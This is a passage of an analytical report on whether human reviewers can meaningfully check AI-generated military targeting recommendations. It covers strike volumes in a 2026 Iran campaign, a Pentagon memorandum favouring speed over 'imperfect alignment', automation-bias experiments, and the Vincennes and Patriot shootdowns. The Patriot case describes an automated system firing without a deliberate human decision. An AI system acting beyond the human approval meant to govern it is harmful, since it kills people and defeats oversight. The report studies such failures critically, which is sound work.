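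A deadline after which the action proceeds changes what even a conscientious reviewer should do. Suppose 100 recommendations arrive in an hour, 10 of them wrong, and *k* is still 0.05. A reviewer who gives each one a full minute gets through 60 and lets through 0.3 errors on average. If the other 40 have to wait, the result is delay. If they go ahead unexamined, they add 4 more errors, for a total of 4.3. Reviewing all 100 for 36 seconds each would let through only 1.7. Under that default, a reviewer who insists on a full minute for each recommendation will therefore let more people die than one who hurries.

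The model leaves out conscience. Some people would check carefully whatever the penalty, and might accept a reprimand to stop a killing they thought was wrong. It also leaves out colleagues, who can make a slow reviewer stand out but can also help. A remark from someone who knows the district may be more useful than ten minutes alone with the file.

The formula assumes that the reviewer knows how often the software is wrong and how likely blame is, but few reviewers could know either. It also assumes that a reviewer with enough time would find any error, although some files lack the information needed to find it. Time pressure may also reduce *k* if it makes people check badly. The model includes only the consequences for the reviewer, but a missile launcher that a reviewer wrongly rejects as a target may later be used to kill someone.

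### Whether volume forces haste

Many commentators infer from the number of strikes that nobody can have checked them properly. They usually cite the opening of Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign in Iran, on 28 February 2026. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to military statements collected by Defense One (2026). Tech Brew adds that AI apparently reduced the staff needed to identify targets there from 2,000 to about 20.

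Probasco took that staffing figure from a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, not from the Iran campaign. In the exercises, the XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The number of people who reviewed targets for the Iran campaign is not public.

Even 20 reviewers could have given each target far more than a glance. With 20 on duty around the clock, they would work 28,800 minutes a day, or about 29 person-minutes for each of 1,000 targets. Manson reports that language models raised the number of targets Maven could process from about 1,000 a day to 5,000. At 5,000, the same staffing would still allow nearly six person-minutes per target.

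These averages, however, overstate the time available for each review. Reviewers also examine candidates that nobody attacks, and if they looked at ten for every target struck, they would have less than three minutes for each instead of 29. A targeting cell also has to match weapons to targets and brief commanders. The work can't be divided evenly either, because some checks need a particular specialist. If one military lawyer had to review all 1,000 targets in a day, that lawyer would have 86 seconds for each, regardless of the number of analysts.

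The opening day is also a poor test because staff could have reviewed many of the first targets, which included headquarters, ships, missile sites and air defences, long before the war. IANS's *US reveals scale of multi-domain Iran strikes* reports that General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the operation "the culmination of months and in some cases years of deliberate planning". Dividing 24 hours by 1,000 therefore shows very little about how long anyone spent on these targets. Early preparation is also risky because a file can go out of date. This appears to have happened with the school in Minab that an American missile hit on the same day.

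The rate then fell. *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026), published by US Central Command, which ran the campaign, gives a total of more than 13,000 targets by 6 April. That is about 325 a day after the opening day, or nearly an hour and a half per target for the 20 imaginary reviewers. But as the prepared list ran down, more of the targets were presumably new, and staff would have had to check those entirely during the war.

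The table compares these rates with +972 Magazine's figures for Israel's wars in Gaza. The comparison is rough because a single "target" may be anything from a rocket launcher to a tower block.

| Campaign | Targets struck | Days | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaza, 2008–09 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
| Gaza, 2012 | about 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
| Gaza, 2014 | 5,266–6,231 | 51 | 103–122 |
| Gaza, 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
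| Gaza, 2023, to 10 November | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |
| Iran, 2026, to 6 April | more than 13,000 | 38 | about 340 |

*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), gives some support to the view that software saves time without reducing scrutiny. In it, Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first led Project Maven, recalls that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If software did all the gathering, the same analysts could handle 33 times as many targets and give each as much thought as before.

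The cut from 2,000 people to 20 is a hundredfold, though. If Cukor's percentages applied to the 2003 cell and the output was the same, each target in the exercises would have had only a third of the human analysis it used to get. His numbers were surely meant as a rough impression, and software now does some of the analysis, so this doesn't measure what happened in the exercises. But it suggests that the cut came partly from people thinking less about each target.

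At strike rates like these, commanders have a good deal of choice over how long review takes. Ten minutes of independent checking on each of 1,000 targets a day requires about seven people on duty at all times, or 21 in total if they work eight-hour shifts. That is a small number for an army that once staffed a single cell with 2,000 people.

### The Pentagon's January 2026 memorandum

The most explicit American statement on speed is a memorandum of 9 January 2026 from the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. In it, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set out a strategy for adopting AI, telling senior leaders that "speed wins" and that they should treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, which in AI research usually refers to whether a system does what its developers and users intend.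 If he meant it that way, he was asking the department to accept some unintended behaviour from the software in order to get it sooner.

Most of the memorandum concerns how quickly the department acquires AI and spreads its use. Hegseth wanted new models in use within 30 days of their public release. He listed testing and certification among the areas where the department must remove "blockers", and he created a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by statute. Officials who refuse a data request from the department's AI office have seven days to justify the refusal. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI are subject to a funding review. These rules put the burden of proof on people who want to slow the adoption of AI.

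The memorandum sets no time limit for reviewing a strike and no penalty for slow review, but its metrics could still affect reviewers indirectly. Hegseth ordered "operational cycle-time metrics" for seven leading projects, with monthly reports to his deputy. One of them, Agent Network, is meant to develop AI agents for decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Hegseth left the department's AI office to define the cycle. If it runs from finding a target to striking it, every minute of human review will worsen the project's figures, and stopping a strike on a wrong target will not improve them. If it covers only software updates, time spent reviewing strikes will not affect the figures.

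### The military case for speed

Some targets can escape during a slow review. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi crews fired Scud missiles from mobile launchers and drove away before American forces could strike them. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Fecteau, an American information operations officer, uses this example in Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026). In such a case, a slow review does not protect the people in the missile's path. Delay can also make a strike less accurate, because the target may move or civilians may arrive after a correct identification.

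Fecteau denies that speed has pushed people out of the process. He writes that analysts still verify the intelligence, lawyers still review the target and commanders still decide. His evidence is mostly doctrine, which describes what officers should do. He also worries that a ranked list of probabilities may encourage reviewers to agree with the software when they should challenge it.

Commanders want to act before the enemy can respond. Admiral Cooper said that AI helped American leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react", according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran during Operation Epic Fury* (2026). General Caine said that by the second week of the war, Iranian drone attacks had fallen by 83% and ballistic missile attacks by 90%. These large declines may well have saved lives on the American side. But the campaign also relied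 on bombers, carriers and months of planning, so the figures do not show how much of the success came from AI, let alone from shorter human review.

Hill and Gerras go furthest in arguing for speed. They argue that in a high-intensity war between networks of sensors and drones, even a short human delay makes the next decision out of date, and the delays compound. They conclude that systems able to kill without human intervention are probably inevitable. Summers agrees that the present form of oversight cannot work at machine speed, but thinks allied governments should redesign it and decide now which judgments stay with people. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions, Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

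Cukor's percentages suggest that the time spent gathering data should be considered separately from the time spent on analysis, although both sides tend to treat the time from detection to strike as a single quantity. If a process took 100 minutes, 97 of them spent gathering data, and software made the gathering instant, a commander could double the analysis from 3 minutes to 6 and the process would still be more than 16 times as fast as before. Those extra 3 minutes might let a mobile launcher escape. They would make almost no difference against a headquarters that has been in the same building for years, so the need for speed is a weak reason to keep the review of such a target short.

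Time pressure also affects some questions more than others. In British practice, Summers explains, a legal adviser considers whether forces could lawfully strike a target, and a policy adviser considers whether they should. A lawful strike may still split a coalition or turn a district against the troops who depend on its help. No fixed rule settles the policy question, so it is difficult to reduce to a score or a checklist item, and a reviewer with only a minute will probably answer just the legal question.

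## What experiments show about people checking machine advice

In the incentive model above, people decide whether to check by weighing what they could lose. Experiments can show what people do when software gives them wrong advice, including people who lose nothing by rejecting it.

### Cadets and the public

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues ran a survey experiment at West Point, the academy that trains US Army officers. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey for a little course credit. The comparison group was 702 members of the public in nine countries, all 25 or younger with some university education, who had done the same exercise in 2022.

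Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country or an adversary. A guide told them to compare the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten test rounds, each with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds. They gave an answer, usually received a recommendation from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change it. The researchers decided at random whether the recommendation was right. They counted it as automation bias when someone switched to a wrong answer that the algorithm had recommended.

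Cadets did this in 3.9% of their trials with an algorithm and the public in 9.0%. These figures cover only the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to work out the answer, and they include trials in which the algorithm was right and nobody could make this mistake. When the advice was wrong, the rates, adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI, were 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4–12.1%) and 18.2% for the public (15.0–21.3%). The intervals do not overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap.

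Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the gap, though they say they can't prove this. The cadets were also much better at the task. In the practice rounds they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, against 52% for the public, who would have scored 50% by guessing. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart has little reason to stick to a first answer. The gap remained after the adjustment for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill. The two surveys were also three years apart, and many people first used a chatbot in that time.

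The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when it described the adviser as still undergoing tests. The description made almost no difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues count this in the cadets' favour, and in a real headquarters it would usually be sensible to give more weight to a tested system. In this exercise, both kinds of adviser were right equally often, so the description was no guide to accuracy, and the cadets had no way to discover that. Officers who rely on a superior's assurance that a system has been tested depend on the quality of the test. The Israeli officers' account of Lavender included an assurance of this kind, based on a sample of several hundred names.

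The survey took about 12 minutes, and nobody who took it was exhausted, in danger or afraid of a reprimand. It therefore shows what people do when they have the means to check and no reason not to. Even then, the cadets accepted about one wrong recommendation in 12. The rate could be lower in real operations, where an analyst may have more training, better sources and a colleague to ask. But the result suggests that capable people will miss some errors even when nobody is pressing them to approve.

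There is less evidence from people already serving. Kahn and colleagues cite surveys by Paul Lushenko, including a 2025 experiment with members of the US military. By their summary, military respondents trust AI in theory but hold conservative views about its proper use and oversight. These findings concern attitudes, and an officer who favours strict oversight in a questionnaire may still approve a bad target during an operation.

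The public sample came from a larger experiment in Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), which included 9,000 adults, 1,000 from each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Horowitz and Kahn expected a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it, and the results fitted that pattern. People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice, people with a little background relied on it too much, and the over-reliance levelled off among those with the most.

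The upper end of that curve is the least certain part. The index of "background" combined knowledge of AI with familiarity and everyday use, and only 25 of the 9,000 respondents answered both knowledge questions correctly, so the experiment provides little evidence about real experts. In the later comparison with cadets, background in AI did not predict who would follow wrong advice, although a test for a straight-line relationship could easily miss a curve. The cadets' results also count against Horowitz and Kahn's justification for surveying the public, which was that military staff should perform no differently on a task like this one.

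### Random advice about whom to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, gave participants a task in which they could not check their answers. They saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, half with a symbol for enemies and half with one for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with the answer at random. The participant could change the answer and then chose whether to fire a missile.

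The researchers reminded participants that mistakes could kill children, and the robot told them that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs. When the robot disagreed, the 135 people in the first experiment still changed their identification in 58.3% of cases, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. In the second experiment, conducted online with 423 people, participants changed their identification in 67.3% of cases, and their accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

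In the second experiment, participants changed their answers in 67.9% of disagreements with the humanoid robot and 65.1% of disagreements with a plain machine that gave its verdicts in a text box, so the robot's human appearance explains little of their willingness to change. Haste does not explain it either, since participants could take as long as they liked over the final image.

Participants had good reason to switch if they thought the robot was competent, because they were on average only about 55% confident in their first answers and nobody ever told them whether they or the robot had been right. In the first experiment, those who switched had started out 49% confident, compared with 66% for those who kept their answers. Their mistake was to assume the robot was competent, and people who rated it as more intelligent switched more often.

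When the robot agreed with them, participants in the first experiment kept their answer 98.8% of the time. Those who kept it became 16 percentage points more confident, although the robot agreed or disagreed at random. An officer who forms a tentative view of a target and then sees that the software's output matches it may also become more confident, whether or not that output is based on independent evidence.

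The participants in this study changed their minds far more often than those in the aircraft survey. The two sets of figures are not strictly comparable, because the aircraft survey included cases in which the wrong advice matched a wrong first answer, so there was nothing to change. But the most likely reason for such a large difference is that people in the easier aircraft rounds could look at the picture and the guide, while Holbrook's participants had only their memory. Holbrook and colleagues stress that they did not intend to model real targeting procedures. Still, a reviewer who sees only a score and a summary is in much the same position as their participants, while one who can open the original image is closer to the cadets in the aircraft survey.

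### Errors of omission and commission

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. In an error of omission, a person fails to notice a problem because the software did not flag it, as when an analyst overlooks a clinic beside the target. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong instruction from the software without checking it or despite evidence against it, as when an analyst approves an attack on a house that the software has wrongly listed. The aircraft survey measured only errors of commission.

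*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that measured both. Eighty students did a simplified version of a pilot's work. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge went into the red or their aircraft passed a marked point. Some students had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told them the aid could fail but the gauges and map were always right.

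The aid missed six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The table shows the average number of correct responses. The 6.0 in the last column comes from subtracting the other figures from the total.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid announced correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid missed | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | 6.0 |
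| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The students with the aid missed about 40% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3%. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, although a glance at the relevant part of the screen would have shown the error. Only one of them followed none of the six wrong instructions, and 23% followed all six.

These students guessed that the aid was right about 82% of the time, when it was right 94% of the time. So people can rely on software too much even while underrating it. They may be busy with something else, as these students were with the joystick. Training that only makes analysts more sceptical of software might therefore do little for an analyst who has several other things to watch.

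The aid still improved performance overall, but whether it is worth having depends on how serious each kind of error is. With it, the students gave about 11 more correct responses on ordinary events and about 6 fewer on the events it got wrong. If each mistake on the events it got wrong were more than about 1.8 times as serious as a mistake on an ordinary event, the students would have done better without it. The difference can be much greater in targeting, where a table of results would count failing to notice a parked lorry and bombing a family as one error each.

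### Rejecting advice that is right

People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting automated advice that is better than their own judgment, a tendency called algorithm aversion. Horowitz and Kahn cite earlier research in which people lost trust in a system after seeing it fail, even if it was normally very reliable, and in which people confident in their own ability wrongly dismissed its advice.

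Aversion was far more common than automation bias in the West Point survey. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice from the algorithm in 44.4% of trials, and the public did so in 45.1%. They conclude that whatever protected the cadets from wrong advice did not make them more willing to accept good advice.

Those percentages may overstate aversion to algorithms. The 236 cadets each did five easier rounds, and an algorithm gave the advice in four of the nine conditions, which makes about 524 trials. The percentages are based on 516 trials, so they appear to include ones in which the algorithm agreed with the cadet's first answer. If so, a cadet who was right, heard the algorithm agree and kept the answer would count as having rejected correct advice. The real rate of aversion could then be much lower, and the survey wouldn't settle which mistake is more common. The figures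 for automation bias don't have this problem, because those trials all involved a switch to a wrong answer.

Aversion to software's advice can lead someone who approves strikes to stop more of its wrong recommendations, but also to dismiss its warnings against attacking. The software may report that a building is on the no-strike list or that an aircraft is civilian, as the Aegis system did before the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Holbrook's participants were somewhat more willing to change their first answer from enemy to civilian than from civilian to enemy, which Holbrook and colleagues take as a sign that they were reluctant to kill even in a simulation.

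Measures to stop people trusting machine advice too much can make them trust it too little, and vice versa. If a commander tells analysts about every failure of the software, they may check its advice more but also dismiss more of its warnings. Well-calibrated analysts accept good advice and reject bad advice. To do this, they need a way to tell the two apart, which a general attitude of trust or suspicion doesn't provide.

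### Reliable systems, rare errors and time pressure

Software that is usually right gives people less practice in finding its mistakes and less reason to look for them. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied.

People also often miss things that seldom appear. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues asked people to search cluttered images for tools, much as a baggage screener looks for weapons. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. A reviewer looking for wrong recommendations faces a similar problem as the software improves, because after a long run of sound recommendations the reviewer expects the next one to be sound too.

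In the incentive model, better software did not always reduce the number of errors the reviewer approved, because a reviewer who weighs whether checking is worthwhile checks less when the software improves. An honest reviewer who is merely used to the software being right may also check less.

A bad system is not preferable just because people check its advice more carefully. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* (2017) reports that 52 students identifying targets in a simulated combat task made more errors with an aid that was right 60% of the time than with one that was right 80% of the time. More careful checking may correct only some of a bad aid's errors.

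The way a system presents its advice can also matter. In Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, a researcher reports that people relied more on AI over time when it gave them direct answers than when it helped them think a question through. When the system later gave wrong guidance, they were worse at spotting even obvious errors. The article summarises this work only briefly, but it suggests that judging a targeting system by its first weeks is risky, because output may rise at once while the loss of vigilance stays hidden until the software makes a serious mistake.

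Time pressure probably increases reliance on software. Horowitz and Kahn offered no hypothesis about this effect because they considered it well established by earlier research. Their aircraft task can't isolate it, because the harder rounds had a shorter time limit but also hid more of the aircraft, and either change could explain any drop in performance.

### Answering for the decision

If people check too little because they face no consequences for being wrong, making them answer for their decisions should make them check more. In *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, Wilkins (2019) found only two published studies that had tested this with automation, and both supported it.

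A 2000 study by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick distinguished errors of omission from errors of commission and varied what participants had to answer for. People who had to account for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, were less prone to automation bias. In the combat identification experiment with 52 students, those with the less reliable aid made more errors than those with the more reliable one only if they did not have to account for their performance.

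Students may respond to this kind of pressure because they otherwise have no stake in the result, whereas professionals already do. When Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits in simulated flights, making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Looking back through the results, the researchers found that pilots who said they felt accountable had double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. The feeling may not have caused the checking, since careful pilots may be the ones who feel accountable. Still, the experiment gives some reason to doubt that a commander can produce careful review merely by telling reviewers they will answer for their mistakes.

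Accountability also slows people down. Wilkins asked 40 people to play a resource-management game with an automated partner, without a researcher in the room. He told half of them that an interview would follow and the other half that nobody was collecting data. Those who expected an interview shared more resources with the partner, and the two groups' scores differed. *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, apparently another account of the same experiment, reports that the group expecting an interview also took more time. The comparison may exaggerate the effect, because people who believe that nobody is recording the game have unusually little reason to try. Even so, a commander who holds reviewers accountable for accuracy should expect them to slow down, and will undo the benefit by punishing them for being slower.

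The audience for the account also matters. Wilkins cites a 1999 review of research on accountability by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, who found that accountability helped most when people knew in advance that they would have to justify themselves but did not know what their audience was like. Military reviewers usually know who their audience is. An analyst whose superior shouts for more targets can guess which decision will be easiest to defend, and may work on justifying approval instead of examining the target. In one of Tetlock's earlier experiments, people who expected to justify their views to someone who disagreed either thought about them in a more complex way or simply shifted them.

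These studies do not show how long the effects last. Most of the experiments were short, as Wilkins points out, and a person may be unusually careful for an hour in a laboratory. An analyst on a six-month deployment might stop expecting questions after a few weeks without any.

### An order not to question, with a penalty for delay

None of the experiments described here combined the two pressures that Israeli officers reported, an instruction to accept the software's output and impatience with slow work. Participants were always free to disagree, and although some had to answer for their mistakes, nobody ordered them to stop checking for errors. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest that laboratory experiments with teams could test the effect of procedures that tell staff to trust an algorithm too much.

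An experiment could give four groups the same recommendations, with the same errors and the same evidence for finding them. The first group would work under ordinary rules. The second would have orders to accept each recommendation unless they could show it was wrong, the third would lose money for every slow answer, and the fourth would face both the order and the penalty. The researchers would need to record what people approved, whether they opened the evidence, and what they privately believed, so that they could distinguish participants who never looked from those who found an error and kept quiet.

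Adding up the effects of the order and the penalty would not reliably predict the result for the last group. If the order alone stopped nearly all checking, the penalty would have little left to reduce. But people might also quietly disobey an order that seemed reckless, and start obeying it only once each check counted against them.

Research on obedience suggests that the order could be powerful. Wilkins cites Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which people gave what they believed were electric shocks to an unseen person because an experimenter told them to. An analyst may find the order easier to follow than Milgram's participants did, because the analyst believes the person named on the list is probably a militant, while the participants thought they were hurting someone who had done nothing wrong. A laboratory could not reproduce the fear of a superior or the grief of a unit that has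 just lost friends, and losing a few dollars is much less serious than damaging a career.

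## The Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns

Unlike volunteers in an experiment, the crews in two well-documented cases expected to be attacked. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after its crew overlooked correct information on their consoles. In the Iraq war of 2003, Patriot air-defence batteries destroyed a British and an American aircraft after the system classified each as a missile. These were defensive weapons, so the crews had far less time to decide than most analysts who review a target list, and more reason to fear missing a real threat.

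### Iran Air 655

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. The airliner was on a scheduled flight to Dubai, and its route took it towards the ship. About seven minutes after takeoff, the Vincennes shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board. The main source is *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (Fogarty, 1988), the report of the American inquiry, published with comments by the senior officers who reviewed it.

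Aegis, the ship's combat system, records its data, so Rear Admiral William Fogarty could compare what the sensors had picked up with what the crew believed. The table compares the recordings from just before impact with the ship's report from later that day.

| | Aegis recordings | The ship's report |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | about 12,900 feet, climbing | 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed | about 380 knots | 445 knots |
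| Transponder codes | Mode III, 6760 | Mode II, 1100; Mode III, 6675 |

A transponder answers a ship's radio query with a code. Mode II is military, while any aircraft can use Mode III. As the airliner left Bandar Abbas, the identification supervisor on the Vincennes selected it on his screen and left it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol moved with the aircraft, but the separate device he used to query transponders stayed pointed at the area around the airport. Atmospheric conditions were carrying signals unusually far, so the Mode II reply he saw may well have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The Navy associated the code in that reply with Iranian F-14 fighters. He announced a possible F-14, and another operator put that label on the ship's large screens.

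A third operator, the tactical information coordinator, queried the aircraft again and got only a Mode III reply, but he remained convinced that it was an F-14. In the last half-minute before Captain Will Rogers decided to fire, the coordinator began reporting that the aircraft was descending, although his console would have shown it climbing.

The large screens could not show altitude, so Rogers relied on his anti-air warfare officer. The officer had the correct altitude on the console in front of him, but he did not look at it before passing on his operators' report. He said he "had no reason to doubt them."

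Fogarty suggests that the coordinator may have confused altitude with range, or called out only the range. As the airliner closed from 15 nautical miles to 10, it climbed from about 11,000 feet to nearly 13,000. Someone who heard only falling numbers could easily have thought it was diving. One man remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which Fogarty traces to the aircraft's height 33 seconds after the first missile struck, when it was already falling into the sea.

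The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence reports had warned of trouble around the Fourth of July. American ships in the area had issued 150 radio challenges in the previous month, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. During the engagement, the Vincennes turned so sharply at 30 knots that books and equipment fell from the desks, and the coordinator ended up shouting his reports.

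After the hearings, Fogarty called in two Navy medical specialists, who thought that stress and expectation had distorted the coordinator's perception. They called this "scenario fulfillment", meaning that a person who is sure what is happening unconsciously fits new information to that belief. They made this diagnosis afterwards, but it would explain why the second transponder query did not change the coordinator's mind.

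Others judged the aircraft more accurately. One officer on the Vincennes jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", the Navy's shorthand for a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. On the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, an operator judged that the aircraft was an airliner. He and a colleague recalled telling their tactical action officer, who did not remember hearing it. The captain of the Sides also decided that the aircraft was no threat, partly because it was heading towards the Vincennes and not his own ship.

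### What Aegis had identified

The Navy's investigation does not support the usual account of the Vincennes shootdown, in which Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its answer. Kahn and colleagues give that account, and this report repeated it above as an example of a warning that people ignored. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his comments that Aegis was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". Its radar could not show the operators how large an aircraft was. An operator first labelled the airliner "unknown, assumed enemy", and the later F-14 label was also a human decision.

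Aegis correctly showed that the aircraft was climbing, and the main system never associated a military code with it. Both facts were evidence against an attack, but neither proved that the aircraft was an airliner, since Iranian military aircraft also used Mode III and sometimes followed civilian air routes.

The Vincennes shootdown is a poor example of algorithm aversion, because no algorithm had recommended holding fire. The mistake came partly from trusting equipment too readily. The identification supervisor believed a reading on one device without establishing which aircraft had sent the signal, and the others accepted his report.

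### Whether a correct report would have stopped the missiles

The officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Crowe thought it unlikely that the false report of a descent had determined Rogers's decision to fire, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still attack and this one had not answered repeated warnings. General George Crist, the regional commander, thought the report might have been pivotal. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied solely on the data in Aegis.

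Rogers' conduct gives some support to Crist and Fogarty. He had planned to fire at 20 miles but waited because the ship had detected no radar signals from the supposed fighter. He might have waited again if he had known that the aircraft was climbing. But it was closing at five or six miles a minute, so he could not have waited long.

The airliner's failure to answer the warnings was weaker evidence of hostile intent than it seemed. The Vincennes sent some of the warnings on a military frequency, and Fogarty thought the airliner's pilot was probably too busy after take-off to monitor the civilian emergency frequency. The wording also left it unclear which aircraft the ship was addressing. A crew that gets no reply should consider how likely an innocent pilot would be to respond, and in this case a response was not very likely.

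Fogarty found no negligence and recommended no discipline. Crist nevertheless sent the anti-air warfare officer a letter of censure, which carried no formal punishment, for failing to check what he told the captain. Crowe objected that the officer's conduct was not culpable and that publicity had made a private letter impossible, and Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci had the letter withdrawn. Crowe placed the main responsibility on Iran for letting an airliner fly into a gunfight. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, the United States apologised and said it would compensate the victims' families.

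Carlucci approved most of Fogarty's recommendations and sent them to the Navy for action. They included redesigning the large screens so that they could show altitude, and finding a way to make the transponder query follow the selected aircraft. Fogarty also wanted crews to practise telling airliners from attackers in crowded airspace. Those changes address the actual errors more directly than a general order to change how much crews trusted Aegis would have.

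### The Patriot shootdowns

In March 2003 a Patriot battery classified a returning British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and shot it down. Both crew members died. The following month another Patriot missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, found that the electronic system for recognising friendly aircraft had "performed very poorly". Exercises had already exposed the problem. Patriot batteries also had weak links to other radars and sometimes to their own battalion headquarters, so a crew that doubted the classification might have had no way to get better information.

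Patriot had otherwise done well. Its crews engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the nine caused damage or casualties among coalition forces. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, so the two shootdowns amount to one per 20,500 sorties. But two of the 11 targets that Patriot crews engaged (18%) were friendly aircraft. As with Lavender's ratings of almost everyone in Gaza, an error rate can be low overall but much higher among the targets.

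The F/A-18 was shot down while a new safeguard was in place. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that commanders responded to the first shootdown by keeping the launchers on standby. The software could stay in automatic mode, but nothing would fire until someone made a launcher ready, which was meant to give people a second look.

Electromagnetic interference then produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted the batteries to prepare, but they were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. When the interceptor began searching for its target, it found no ballistic missile and locked on to the F/A-18. The safeguard required a human decision, but the director either did not know or did not remember that his order would cause a launch.

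### Training crews to trust Patriot

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, traces the problem to the origins of the automatic mode. Engineers had adapted its logic from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where crews had little time to react and few innocent aircraft were present. Patriot worked much lower, among friendly planes and ambiguous signals. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it therefore told crews not to use the automatic mode.

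That caution faded after the Gulf War of 1991. Intercepting ballistic missiles required more automation, and the Army was convinced that Patriot had done very well. The Army then shortened training and staffed the crews with less experienced people. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning about the risks of automated air defence, but he could not persuade the people who developed the system and its training to be more careful.

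Hawley writes that by 2003 the Army's position was that crews should trust the system without question. Crews practised set drills until they qualified for duty, and the Army's own inquiry later criticised this training for neglecting critical thinking. The drills prepared crews to react to a threat on the screen but gave them little practice in judging whether it was real. Hawley has a stake in this account because the shootdowns vindicated his warnings, but the Defense Science Board also found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

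The lack of time made the operators' task harder. General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". An operator who has watched a quiet screen all day must suddenly understand the situation well enough to overrule the machine. Hawley thinks people are very bad at this, and that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. He says officials accepted little more than "a warm body" at the console as meeting the requirement for human control.

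### Blame and changes after 2003

Patriot operators can stop a missile after launch, and an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not doing so. The board thought he had enough evidence to realise the mistake. Hawley calls this hindsight and argues that the crews in both shootdowns had done what the Army trained them to do. The director gave a badly mistaken order, but he had not designed the automatic mode, shortened the training or encouraged crews to believe that the system was always right.

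After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which had operational control of the batteries, barred them from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to get that permission, so the order largely ended Patriot's role in the war. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop. If it had, the order that protected friendly pilots could have led to deaths on the ground.

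The Army later added more oversight of firing decisions. It put similar incidents into its training and taught operators how to question a classification. As of 2017, however, Hawley reported that courses were still too short and that soldiers moved on before they became proficient. In tests, crews still made mistakes like those of 2003, particularly when events departed from the script.

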